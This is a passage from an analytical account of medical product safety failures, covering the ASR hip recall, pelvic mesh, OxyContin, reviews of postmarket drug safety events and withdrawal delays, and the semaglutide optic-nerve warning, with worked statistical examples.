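This spares companies pointless trials when they make a small change to a familiar product. But small changes can add up, because the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh descended from 33 earlier devices. A predicate can also be faulty. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled.

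DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold two versions of a hip implant called the ASR, both with metal surfaces that moved against each other. One replaced the whole joint, while the other, a resurfacing implant, put a metal cap over the patient's own bone. Both used the same cup for the socket. MedCity News (2010) reported that the total hip entered the American market in 2005 through 510(k) clearance. The FDA considered resurfacing a new procedure and required a clinical trial. DePuy submitted its data in late 2007 but withdrew the application in 2009, so it never sold the resurfacing version in the United States.

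Australia allowed both versions after an assessment by a British standards body, without requiring clinical evidence specific to a new hip. Johnson & Johnson argued against more testing before sale because some problems appear only after extensive use, according to *High revision rates*, a chapter of an Australian Senate inquiry report.

That argument is reasonable for rare harms, but the ASR's failures were common. In Australia, the five-year revision rate was 10.9% for the resurfacing version and 4% for all other resurfacing hips, according to *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement*. By the sample-size formula used earlier for heart attacks, a trial with about 220 people per group would have had an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Five years is a long time to delay a useful implant, but patients could already get other hip implants that worked well.

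### The ASR hip, from warning to recall

The Australian registry first raised concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006, when its revision rate was high but not significantly so. In 2007, the registry identified it as an outlier, with more than twice the revision rate of other resurfacing hips. In 2008, it also identified the total hip as an outlier.

In September 2007, DePuy's parent company met Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), and proposed extra training for surgeons. The TGA's advisers agreed that the ASR might be hard to fit. But the registry was comparing it with other resurfacing hips, which surgeons also find difficult to fit, so any extra difficulty with the ASR was a fault in the product.

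The TGA's advisers did not meet between June 2008 and December 2009, partly because the agency was reviewing how it handled registry data. DePuy withdrew both versions from Australia that December, more than two years after the registry had reported the resurfacing hip to the TGA. The company recalled them worldwide in August 2010, after new data arrived from the registry for England and Wales. About 93,000 people had received one, including more than 5,500 Australians.

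| Revision rate | ASR resurfacing | ASR total hip |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, at five years (2010 report) | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Britain, at five years (2010) | about 12% | about 13% |
| Australia, at six years (2011 data) | 11.1% | 13.6% |

By comparison, British guidelines set a benchmark of 10% after ten years, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*.

The Australian revision rate for the total hip rose steeply between the two reports. Some of the increase may reflect faster wear, but the recall probably also led patients to seek tests and surgeons to operate sooner. The recall can't explain the warnings of 2007 and 2008, which came before it.

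When DePuy announced the worldwide recall, it said earlier data had shown the ASR performing in line with similar hips. It also said it had already decided to discontinue the product because of falling demand, as Healio (2010) reported. The claim about performance is hard to accept because, according to minutes in the Senate report, the manufacturer had told the TGA by May 2008 that the resurfacing version's revision rate was unacceptable. In March 2010, DePuy had also written to American doctors about the high failure rate in Australia.

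Manufacturer reports would have been a poor substitute for the registry. The TGA eventually received 401 reports about the ASR from Johnson & Johnson, but it had received only 69 of them when the ASR was withdrawn in Australia. If just 5% of Australian recipients had needed a revision by then, there should have been about 280 reports.

The registry's findings also didn't reach every patient. One woman received a resurfacing implant in November 2008, 14 months after the registry had warned the TGA, and learned of the problem from a television programme. When the inquiry took evidence, only 15 of the 76 devices flagged by the registry had left the market. A TGA official said many of the others were still useful. That may be true, but patients needed to know about these devices' higher revision rates before agreeing to surgery.

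The ASR wore down and released particles of cobalt and chromium, which could inflame and destroy nearby bone and muscle. Matharu, Pandit and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse reactions to metal debris occur with all types of hip replacement*, studied 3,340 revisions for such reactions in the British registry and found that some involved hips that were not metal-on-metal. The brand still mattered a great deal. The ADEPT, another metal resurfacing hip, has been used in Australia since 2005 and is now the most common one there, according to *Seventeen-year outcomes for a contemporary total hip resurfacing prosthesis in Australia*.

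### Why nobody counted the injuries from mesh

Surgeons use plastic mesh for two conditions that often follow childbirth. In prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel drops and pushes into the vagina. In stress incontinence, urine leaks when a woman coughs or exercises. A narrow strip of mesh can support the tube that carries urine out of the bladder. The FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for incontinence in 1996 and the first for prolapse in 2002, according to FDA records.

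Britain's main account of the harm from mesh is the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review's *First Do No Harm* (2020), which also examined two medicines. Women described severe pain, infections, nerve damage and the loss of their sex lives. Some could no longer walk unaided. The review could not establish how many women had received mesh or what share had suffered complications.

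The operation spread quickly despite little long-term evidence. In October 1999, a British committee with no power to enforce its decisions classified a mesh tape made by Ethicon, another Johnson & Johnson company, as suitable only for research. Ethicon objected, and three months later the committee reclassified the tape as safe to use, relying on conference abstracts. By 2001, implanting the tape was the most common operation for stress incontinence in Britain.

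Surgeons had a randomised trial from 2002, paid for by Ethicon, that compared the tape with an older operation in 344 women. It reported a slightly higher cure rate, faster recovery and fewer complications after surgery for the tape. But some injuries appeared only years after surgery, and women told the review that researchers had often asked about leaking but not about pain or sex.

Suppose 1,000 women have mesh implanted for incontinence. After a year, 850 no longer leak, but 50 of those 850 have severe pain, and surgeons have removed the mesh from only ten women. A study that measures only leaking will report an 85% success rate, and a registry that counts only repeat operations will report a 1% failure rate. At least 40 of the 50 women in severe pain will not appear as failures in either.

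Hospital records didn't provide the missing information. English hospitals had no specific code for mesh tapes until 2006–2007, about eight years after the first went on sale, and the national figures left out private surgery. Years after her operation, a woman might not know that she had mesh, especially if her surgeon had called it a "tape" or "sling". Some doctors blamed women's symptoms on the menopause.

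In the United States, the FDA received reports of injuries, but these had the same gaps as its reports on drugs. According to the FDA's *Considerations about Surgical Mesh for SUI*, the reported complications other than mesh wearing through tissue can also follow surgery without mesh.

In an Australian court case, Ethicon conceded that it had known from the start that its devices could cause "life-altering" chronic pain. But its instructions for the tape did not warn of lasting pain during sex until 2015. Ethicon said it would appeal against the judgment.

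### The American order and the uses that remain

In January 2016, the FDA moved mesh used to repair prolapse through the vagina into its highest-risk class, which required manufacturers to apply for full approval. FDA (2016) explains that its advisers thought the safety of this use was not well established and that, in some parts of the vagina, mesh might work no better than stitching the woman's own tissue.

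On April 16, 2019, the FDA ordered the two remaining makers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling these products. The agency wanted proof that mesh worked better than surgery without it, and it said the companies had not supplied that proof, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA orders manufacturers of surgical pelvic mesh to stop selling all devices* (2019).

The companies still had to finish their studies. MedTech Dive reported that Boston Scientific's study found repair with mesh no less safe than repair without it, although almost 5% of women with one product had mesh exposed through the vaginal wall within three years. Coloplast's study of 810 women also found similar results overall with and without mesh. In one of its three groups, prolapse returned in 18% of women with mesh and 27% of those without. If that group contained a third of the women, split equally between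 treatments, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

These results support the FDA's order. If mesh works only about as well as ordinary repair, most women have little reason to accept the extra risk of mesh exposure. Some may have benefited, but the studies didn't establish which ones. Final results first appeared in 2021, 19 years after the FDA cleared mesh for prolapse.

The order did not cover mesh for incontinence or mesh that surgeons place through the abdomen (ACOG, 2025). American surgeons still commonly use mesh slings for incontinence. On the review's recommendation, England paused that use in July 2018, except in special circumstances. The review decided against recommending a complete ban because mesh might be the only suitable option for some women.

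British regulators had long said that the benefits of mesh for incontinence outweighed the risks. The trial gave them some evidence of benefit, but without reliable complication rates they couldn't know how large the risks were. The review couldn't settle the question either, because its task was to hear from injured women and few women who had done well contacted it. A pause while researchers collected better data was therefore more sensible than a permanent ban or unrestricted use.

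### Registries and device reports today

The review called for a database of every mesh implant and removal, linked to a registry that would collect women's own reports of their symptoms. The health secretary ordered work on the database in November 2019. Australia's joint registry now also publishes patient-reported results, which could reveal pain that never leads to another operation.

*Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources* drew on the national registries of Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Sweden and Switzerland, which publicly name hip and knee implants with unusually high revision rates. Their rules differ, according to *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*, so one registry may flag an implant that another does not.

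The FDA's merger of its reporting databases includes device reports, but measuring how often an implant causes harm still requires a registry or a study. Hilzenrath found in September 2026 that many of the studies the agency has ordered for drugs and devices were behind schedule.

### What a recall cannot undo

A patient can stop taking a harmful pill, but removing an implant requires surgery. Graves, the director of Australia's registry, warns in *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011) that revision surgery carries significant risks, including death, and that the results for patients with ASR hips were often disappointing.

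If 14% of the 93,000 ASR recipients needed a revision within six years, about 80,000 did not. Replacing all those working hips as a precaution would have killed about 160 people if 1 in 500 patients died from the operation, and some of them might never have had trouble with their hips. Waiting was risky too, because metal particles could damage bone before a patient felt pain. Blood tests could detect the metal, but in 2011 surgeons didn't know what level justified an operation.

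Even a successful removal may come too late to prevent further problems. One Australian man had his ASR hip replaced in November 2010. Dead bone left by the first implant prevented the new one from attaching properly, and the new implant's stem snapped within a year.

Mesh can be harder to remove than a hip implant because tissue grows through it. The review found that specialists disagreed about whether to remove all or only part of it, and that few surgeons could remove some types completely. There was little long-term evidence on how women fared after removal, so surgeons could not reliably tell a woman in pain how likely she was to improve.

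## Death and addiction statistics: OxyContin

Hip registries record the brand of every implant, but nobody records the brand of drug involved in every overdose death. Opioids, the group of drugs that includes morphine and heroin, killed almost 500,000 Americans in the two decades after 1999. Economists first published a serious estimate of OxyContin's contribution to these deaths in 2021, 25 years after the painkiller went on sale.

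### The 1995 approval

OxyContin is a tablet of oxycodone, a morphine-like drug, that releases its dose over 12 hours. The FDA approved it in December 1995, and Purdue Pharma launched it the next month. Purdue Pharma (2019) defends the approval by citing 24 studies with more than 700 patients. Fourteen of these measured how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and only six were well-controlled clinical trials.

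The original label said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The idea was that people who abuse opioids want a sudden rush, which a slow-release tablet doesn't give. The FDA also knew that Purdue had sold a slow-release morphine tablet, MS Contin, for years without many reports of abuse.

This reasoning holds only if people swallow the tablet whole. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that crushing a tablet was already known in 1996 to release 68% of its oxycodone. A crushed tablet therefore gave the user most of a 12-hour dose at once.

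Purdue Pharma (2017) says that the FDA suggested the sentence and that the company's focus groups had no influence on it. If so, the FDA shares the blame, because the evidence for it came largely from other drugs. Purdue's supporting references include a comparison of diazepam and oxazepam, which are sedatives, not opioids.

### A five-sentence letter

Purdue's marketing also relied on a 1980 letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to support the claim that the risk of addiction was "much less than one percent". According to Becker, a doctor writing in the *BMJ*, the five-sentence letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received opioids.

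The letter covered nearly 12,000 patients, far more than most drug trials enrol, but they took opioids in hospital, where staff controlled the doses. David Juurlink of the University of Toronto told The Christian Science Monitor, in *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter*, that hospital databases in 1980 were too limited to rule out missed cases, including any discovered after patients went home. The letter therefore provided almost no evidence about people taking opioids at home for months.

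Juurlink and his colleagues traced 608 later citations of the letter. Most used it as evidence that addiction was rare, and nearly 500 did not mention that the patients had been in hospital, according to The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter*. The researchers believe these citations contributed to the crisis by reassuring doctors, though citation counts don't measure changes in prescribing. Purdue also took its message directly to doctors, expanding its sales force from 318 to 671 people and its list of target doctors from 33,000 to 94,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. Annual OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001.

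### Why the usual data missed it

The approval trials were short and were not designed to measure addiction, which can take months or years to develop. Enrolling more patients would not have solved this. With a 5% addiction rate among long-term users, researchers would have found about 35 cases among 700 patients, but only if they had followed the patients for long enough and asked the right questions. The trials also couldn't include people who would later buy the tablets from a patient or find them in a relative's bathroom cabinet.

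Spontaneous reports were a poor substitute for death and addiction statistics. A doctor treating someone who had crushed and injected OxyContin could easily see the overdose as the patient's own doing rather than a side effect. Addiction was also a known risk of opioids, so regulators learned nothing new from a single report. A lawyer for Purdue later blamed the epidemic on doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and on people who supplied the drug illegally.

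People who abused OxyContin did contribute to the deaths, but regulators had withdrawn other drugs because of abuse, and they didn't need to decide who was at fault before counting the deaths. If a tablet gives an intense high when crushed, the maker and the regulator should expect some people to crush it.

Death certificate data do not show how many deaths involved OxyContin, because officials code deaths by type of drug rather than brand. Since 1999, oxycodone has shared a code with hydrocodone, another common painkiller. Some certificates for overdose deaths list no drug. Before 1999, the codes did not reliably distinguish types of opioid, so OxyContin's first three years are especially hard to study.

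The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had sales data because manufacturers and distributors must report their oxycodone deliveries. Its public figures name the ingredient but not the brand, yet they were still a strong warning. Oxycodone shipments per person rose by 479% between 1997 and 2003, according to *Prescription Opioid Usage and Abuse Relationships*. Over the same period, prescription opioids rose from 2% to 5.1% of drug rehabilitation admissions.

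States where oxycodone shipments grew most also tended to have the largest increases in these admissions. Growth in oxycodone shipments accounted statistically for 42% of the variation between states, compared with 3% for hydrocodone. This correlation doesn't prove that the shipments caused the addiction, since already addicted people also increase demand. But it would have justified an investigation, and drug safety regulators were not using the data to look for this kind of harm.

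People closer to the patients noticed the problem sooner. Art Van Zee, a doctor in a coal-mining county in Virginia, and Jay McCloskey, the chief federal prosecutor in Maine, were among those who raised the alarm around 2000. Patients and the police could tell them which tablets people were taking, but an official could not learn this from national death statistics.

### Five states with special prescription forms

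Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, found a way to study OxyContin without knowing which brand each person had taken. When the drug went on sale, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on triplicate forms, with one copy each for the doctor, the pharmacy and a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Before the launch, Purdue's market researchers advised the company to promote OxyContin only in states without the forms. In 2000, those states received more than twice as much OxyContin per person as the five triplicate states.

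The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose yearly overdose deaths rise from 5 to 8 per 100,000 people in states with the forms and from 4 to 12 in states without them. The increases are 3 and 8, so the method attributes the difference of 5 to greater exposure to OxyContin. This is valid only if deaths would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups. In the real data, the triplicate states had higher death rates before 1996, but the trends in the two groups were similar.

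| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that if the other states had also required triplicate prescription forms when OxyContin launched, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017.

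The forms alone do not seem to explain the difference. Indiana and Michigan had abolished theirs in 1994, and their overdose deaths then rose about as fast as in states that had never used them. The five triplicate states had all dropped their forms by 2004, yet their deaths continued to rise more slowly. Purdue's marketing is a plausible explanation. The company concentrated on doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, so its early choice of states would have had lasting effects. From 2013 to 2016, doctors in the other states still received 44 to 71% more per resident in OxyContin-related payments, such as meals and travel.

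Other checks support the study. Most hydrocodone products did not require the forms, and the two groups of states received almost the same amount of hydrocodone per person. Suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease did not follow the pattern of overdose deaths. The researchers also tried every possible set of five other states, and none had such slow growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

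The main weakness is that only five states had the forms, and any other difference between those states and the rest over 20 years could affect the result. For example, fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, might have reached their drug markets later. This is less of a concern because the result held when the researchers allowed for different regional trends. The estimate for 2001–2010 is probably the most reliable, since most opioid deaths then still involved prescription drugs. The researchers also had no state-by-state figures for Purdue's marketing at the launch, and they didn't try to measure how much pain OxyContin had relieved.

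They also calculated that OxyContin accounted for 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996. This figure is much less certain because it relies on an estimate of deaths in a country without OxyContin, and every state had some. Kaestner (2023), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, called the study's evidence "largely uninformative" about OxyContin's role. He accepts that the drug caused some of the increase, but only as part of a broad rise in opioid prescribing. The journal noted that the original researchers had very little time to reply.

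Kaestner is right that the rise was broad. *Mortality and Socioeconomic Consequences of Prescription Opioids* (Kaestner, 2020) reports that American doctors wrote about 75 million opioid prescriptions in 1992 and 220 million in 2011. OxyContin's 7.2 million prescriptions in 2001 were less than a tenth of the 1992 total. But the prescription count understates OxyContin's importance, because the tablets contained high doses. Prescriptions for other oxycodone products also rose faster in the states without triplicate forms, perhaps because Purdue's marketing made doctors more comfortable with strong opioids in general. Kaestner's criticism is a good reason to distrust the 79% figure, but it does not explain why the five states did so much better than the rest.

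*Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* (Powell, 2025) used the same comparison and found that OxyContin's launch increased deaths in all demographic groups, particularly among people who had not gone to college. Powell also worked on the 2021 study, so this paper adds detail but not independent confirmation.

### What else drove the deaths

Many doctors had come to believe they were undertreating pain. In 1996, two American pain societies supported opioids for long-term pain not caused by cancer, and many states then removed penalties for prescribing high doses over long periods, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. Other companies also promoted opioids, including Johnson & Johnson, which agreed to pay $5 billion in a nationwide settlement, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and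 Opioid Marketing to Veterans*.

Some economists blame the rise in overdose deaths on worsening job prospects and social conditions, which may have made people more likely to take drugs. Overdose deaths had also been growing exponentially since at least the late 1970s, according to research described by the Cato Institute. The death rate would therefore probably have risen somewhat even without OxyContin. Later, heroin and then fentanyl from illegal dealers caused a growing share of the deaths.

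### The harder tablet and the move to heroin

In August 2010, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush. FDA (2013) approved a label saying that the new tablet should be difficult to inject and less likely to be snorted. The agency also decided that the original had been withdrawn for safety reasons and refused to accept generic copies of it. This protected Purdue from cheaper versions of its old tablet. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* argues that competition had motivated the change. The FDA's decision was still sound, because the new tablet relieved pain equally well and was harder to abuse.

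Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2016), in *"Abuse-Deterrent Opioid" is an Oxymoron*, quotes FDA guidance acknowledging that designs like the new one had not been shown to stop the most common form of abuse, swallowing several tablets whole.

The change also did nothing to treat people who were already dependent on opioids and would suffer withdrawal symptoms if they stopped taking them. Heroin relieves those symptoms. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths rose much faster after the change in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states for longer and concluded that the change had stimulated the growth of illegal drug markets. Deaths from fentanyl, which dealers mixed into heroin, later grew faster in the states with more misuse before the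 change.

A safer tablet can increase deaths even if most users benefit. Suppose 10,000 people misuse a painkiller and 1% of them die each year, which is 100 deaths. After the tablet changes, 7,000 reduce their use and their death rate halves to 0.5%, while the other 3,000 switch to heroin, which kills 3% of them a year. The first group now has 35 deaths a year and the second has 90, for a total of 125.

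Researchers disagree about how much of the shift to heroin the new tablet caused. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* points out that most opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia between 2006 and 2014 were products other than OxyContin, and that supplies of those products later fell too. Some people may have turned to heroin because they could no longer get any prescription opioid. In either case, reducing the supply of pills left dependent people needing treatment. Changing OxyContin was still worthwhile for people who had not yet begun to misuse it.

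### Penalties and new requirements

In 2007, Purdue paid about $600 million over its misleading marketing of OxyContin, and three executives pleaded guilty. Yet the drug brought in $3.1 billion in 2010 alone. Purdue later pleaded guilty to further federal charges. According to Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity*, the conduct in its two criminal cases included misleading regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors.

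Facing thousands of lawsuits, Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Under a 2021 plan, its owners, the Sackler family, would have paid $4.3 billion and received lifelong protection from claims, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). The US Supreme Court struck down parts of the plan in 2024. A $7.4 billion settlement replaced it and took effect on May 1, 2026, three days after a court sentenced Purdue in the second criminal case. The settlement is less than two and a half times OxyContin's 2010 sales, and only $865 million of it is for individual claimants.

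Purdue has closed. A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over its operations and still makes opioids but is barred from advertising them or lobbying, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*. The Sacklers may no longer sell opioids in the United States. Purdue and the family must also release more than 30 million documents, which may show how much the company spent on marketing in each state.

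The claim that slow absorption reduces abuse had disappeared from OxyContin's label by the early 2000s. In July 2025, the FDA ordered makers of opioid painkillers to describe the risks of long-term use more clearly on their labels. It had also required companies to run a randomised trial of the benefits and risks of long-term use, almost 30 years after it approved OxyContin.

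## Reviews of regulators' records: how often, how late and who noticed first

OxyContin and Mediator became famous because many people died, so they are a poor guide to how often an approved drug turns out to be dangerous. To estimate that, researchers have to start with every drug approved in some period and check what happened to each one.

### One new drug in three

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They tracked them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. According to their abstract, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one "safety event" after approval. There were 123 events: 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety communications (public FDA notices about a risk) and three withdrawals. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

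The count gives equal weight to events with very different consequences. An FDA warning to doctors about a rare rash counts as one event, as does the withdrawal of a drug that killed people. The 32% is therefore the share of drugs for which the FDA later added important safety information. Only three of the 222, or about 1 in 74, proved harmful enough to be withdrawn.

Other definitions give very different figures. Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, counted every safety-related label change for 214 rare-disease drugs and found that 69% had at least one. Only 14.5% had a new or strengthened boxed warning or a suspension, and none was permanently withdrawn for safety. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* also gives 69%, for 52 cancer drugs, but by Downing's narrower definition the figure would be at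 most 23%.

A new boxed warning often concerns a risk that doctors already knew about. In *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, 14 of 19 new boxed warnings came after a milder FDA warning about the same risk, a median of 3.6 years later. Downing's figure of 4.2 years may therefore overstate how long the FDA took to learn of some problems.

Downing's team also looked for features that predicted trouble:

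| Feature of the drug or its approval | Rate of safety events compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric illness | 3.78 times | 1.77 to 8.06 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 times | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Biologic (made from living cells) | 1.93 times | 1.06 to 3.52 |
| Approved close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 times | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.46 times | 0.24 to 0.87 |

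The drugs with the quickest reviews had fewer events, which suggests that haste was not the cause. Perhaps reviewers finish early when a drug is straightforward and take until close to the deadline when the data are troubling. The psychiatric figure may partly reflect warnings that cover a whole class of drugs, such as the one on antidepressants and suicidal thoughts, because a single decision can add an event to many drugs.

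More safety events could mean that drugs are more dangerous or that regulators are more attentive. Downing said in an email that the analysis could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of problems, though he thought they could probably find some of them sooner (quoted in Brennan, 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*).

### How long withdrawals take

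Downing's study included only three withdrawals, too few to show much about how quickly dangerous drugs leave the market. A 2016 review by Onakpoya and colleagues covered 462 withdrawn products and recorded when each went on sale, when someone first published a report of the harm, and when the first country withdrew the product.

| Median interval | All 462 products | 286 products launched after 1960 |
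|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two rows do not add up to the third because each median is the middle value of a separate list.

Reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs, but the wait between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten among drugs launched after 1960. The 2015 review by Onakpoya and colleagues found the same for deaths. Of 81 products launched after 1950 and withdrawn because of deaths, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death and 38 took more than two years. Drugs that killed people through overdose took 13 years on average to be withdrawn, compared with four years for drugs that killed at ordinary doses. Regulators may have been slower to blame a drug when the patient had overdosed, as they were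 with OxyContin.

Part of the apparent improvement in reporting may arise because the reviews include only drugs withdrawn by 2013. Suppose companies launched three harmful drugs in 1970 and three more in 2000, and each set was withdrawn after 5, 15 and 25 years. A researcher looking back from 2013 would find all three drugs from 1970, with an average delay of 15 years, but only the first from 2000, with a delay of five years. Delays would seem to have fallen by two-thirds although they had not changed.

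The same effect should have made the wait between report and withdrawal appear to shrink, but it didn't. Regulators may have been getting slower, but earlier reporting can also lengthen the wait. If a drug would leave the market in its seventh year regardless of when harm is first reported, moving the first report from year four to year one stretches the wait from three years to six, even though no patient is worse off. The trend is therefore hard to interpret. A firmer finding is that nearly half the drugs in the 2015 review stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death.

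Onakpoya and colleagues conclude that some deaths were avoidable. That must be true of some drugs, but lists of withdrawn products can't show how many, because they omit every drug that had a similar early report but turned out not to have caused the harm. If regulators receive reports of deaths linked to 500 drugs and rightly clear 400 of them, a review of withdrawn drugs will leave out those 400 and make a single death report look like much stronger evidence than it is.

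The lists can also make the evidence behind withdrawals look weaker than it was. In the 2016 review, the "case reports" level, which accounted for 71% of withdrawals, was defined to include case-control studies, so a study as good as Frachon's would fall into the same level as one doctor's letter.

### Noticing a harm and confirming it

Doctors usually notice first. For 72 of the 95 drugs in the 2015 review, a physician published the first report of a death. The first report went to a regulator in 17 cases and came from a clinical trial in two. The remaining sources included a coroner and a government inquiry. The search relied heavily on medical journals, which favours people who write for them, but doctors also send many of the reports that regulators receive.

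Health records have seldom provided the first suspicion. In the review of more than 2,400 signals cited by Norén and colleagues, the 2.9% based on such data were mostly checks on suspicions from elsewhere. (The percentage comes from a personal communication, so outsiders can't easily verify it.)

Case reports are much less useful for confirming a harm, and researchers often don't follow them up. The 2015 review cites a study of 63 suspected side effects that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. Researchers never evaluated 52 of them in detail, and studies with a comparison group supported only three.

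*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that the European Union's drug safety committee assessed between 2012 and 2016. Case reports supported 87% of them. The committee changed the label in 18 of the 20 cases (90%) where at least three types of evidence agreed, such as case reports, trials and animal studies, compared with 83 of the other 152 (55%).

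A label change was also more likely when there was a plausible mechanism (73% against 39%), but not when the number of reports was disproportionate (56% against 60%). This casts a little doubt on the usefulness of the statistical screens that regulators run on their databases. But these figures only show what persuaded the committee, which could have been wrong. The committee often had little confirmation, since 43% of the label changes relied on spontaneous reports alone.

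Montané and Santesmases (2023), in *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, studied 92 alerts to health professionals from 2013 to 2019 and traced 33% of them to spontaneous reports, 17% to trials and 9% to observational studies. Another 23% had several sources, and the rest gave no source. The 33% does not conflict with the 87% from Insani's team, because that team counted a signal under every source that supported it, whereas the Spanish study put alerts with several sources in a separate group. Eight of the Spanish alerts led to a withdrawal.

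The table applies the distinction to the main cases from earlier sections. The delay runs from the first clear warning to the first major action, usually a withdrawal.

| Product | Who noticed first | What confirmed the harm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A paediatrician and a patient's mother | Comparison of exposed and unexposed babies | 15 days |
| DES | Hospital gynaecologists | Case-control study, then cohorts | Less than a year |
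| Fen-phen | Ultrasound technicians | Heart scans with comparison groups | 10 weeks |
| Benfluorex | Doctors | Case-control study, insurance records, a trial | 10 years |
| Troglitazone | Trial investigators, then doctors | Reviews of liver failure reports | Over 2 years (US) |
| Rofecoxib | Trial investigators | Placebo-controlled trial | Nearly 4 years |
| Rosiglitazone | Outside researchers pooling trials | Heart attacks still disputed | About 3 years (Europe) |
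| RotaShield | Trial investigators, then people reporting cases | Case-control and health-plan studies | 11 months |
| Pandemrix | Doctors | Health records | 11 months |
| ASR hip | Australia's registry | A second national registry | Over 2 years |
| Mesh for incontinence | The maker, by its own later admission | No reliable complication rate | About 20 years (England) |
| OxyContin | Local doctors and a prosecutor | Comparison of states | About 10 years |

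These well-known cases illustrate different kinds of evidence, so they can't show which kind usually comes first. In these cases, the longest delays, such as those for mesh and benfluorex, came after someone had noticed the harm. Action was quickest when the injury was unusual and patients could easily do without the product.

### Semaglutide and the optic nerve

Regulators recently acted on a suspected harm from semaglutide that researchers have not fully confirmed. Semaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss. In July 2024, a *JAMA Ophthalmology* study of eye-clinic patients linked the drug to NAION (non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy), in which poor blood flow damages the optic nerve. Patients suddenly lose some or all of the sight in one eye, often permanently.

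Two Danish studies then gave similar results. In December 2024, when Denmark had 19 reported cases of NAION, its regulator announced a review, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) followed within days, according to Armstrong's *EU Regulators Confirm Rare Vision Loss Risk for Novo's Semaglutide*. In June 2025, the EMA's safety committee concluded that NAION was a very rare side effect of semaglutide and recommended adding it to the label. Studies of adults with diabetes suggested that the drug roughly doubled the risk, adding about one case per 10,000 people treated for a year.

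The FDA ordered a warning for every GLP-1 drug, including Eli Lilly's Mounjaro and Zepbound, on November 9, 2026, 17 months after the European committee acted. BioSpace's *FDA orders class-wide GLP-1 label update* reports that the FDA found 15 probable cases of NAION in 126 trials, ten among people on GLP-1 drugs and five among people on placebo. The rates per 100,000 patient-years were 6.4 for people on GLP-1 drugs and 3.8 for everyone in the comparison groups.

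That difference could easily be due to chance. The rates imply that people on GLP-1 drugs accounted for about 54% of the observation time. If the drugs had no effect, there would still be about a 24% chance of at least ten of the 15 cases falling in that group. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need to follow about 1.2 million people per group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.8 to 6.4.

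In the FDA's study of health records, NAION was more common among people with type 2 diabetes who took GLP-1 drugs than among those who took DPP-4 inhibitors, an older group of drugs, but no more common than among those who took SGLT2 inhibitors. Doctors prescribe both GLP-1 drugs and SGLT2 inhibitors partly to protect the heart, so the patients who take them may be more alike, which would make that comparison fairer. But SGLT2 inhibitors could also carry a similar risk.

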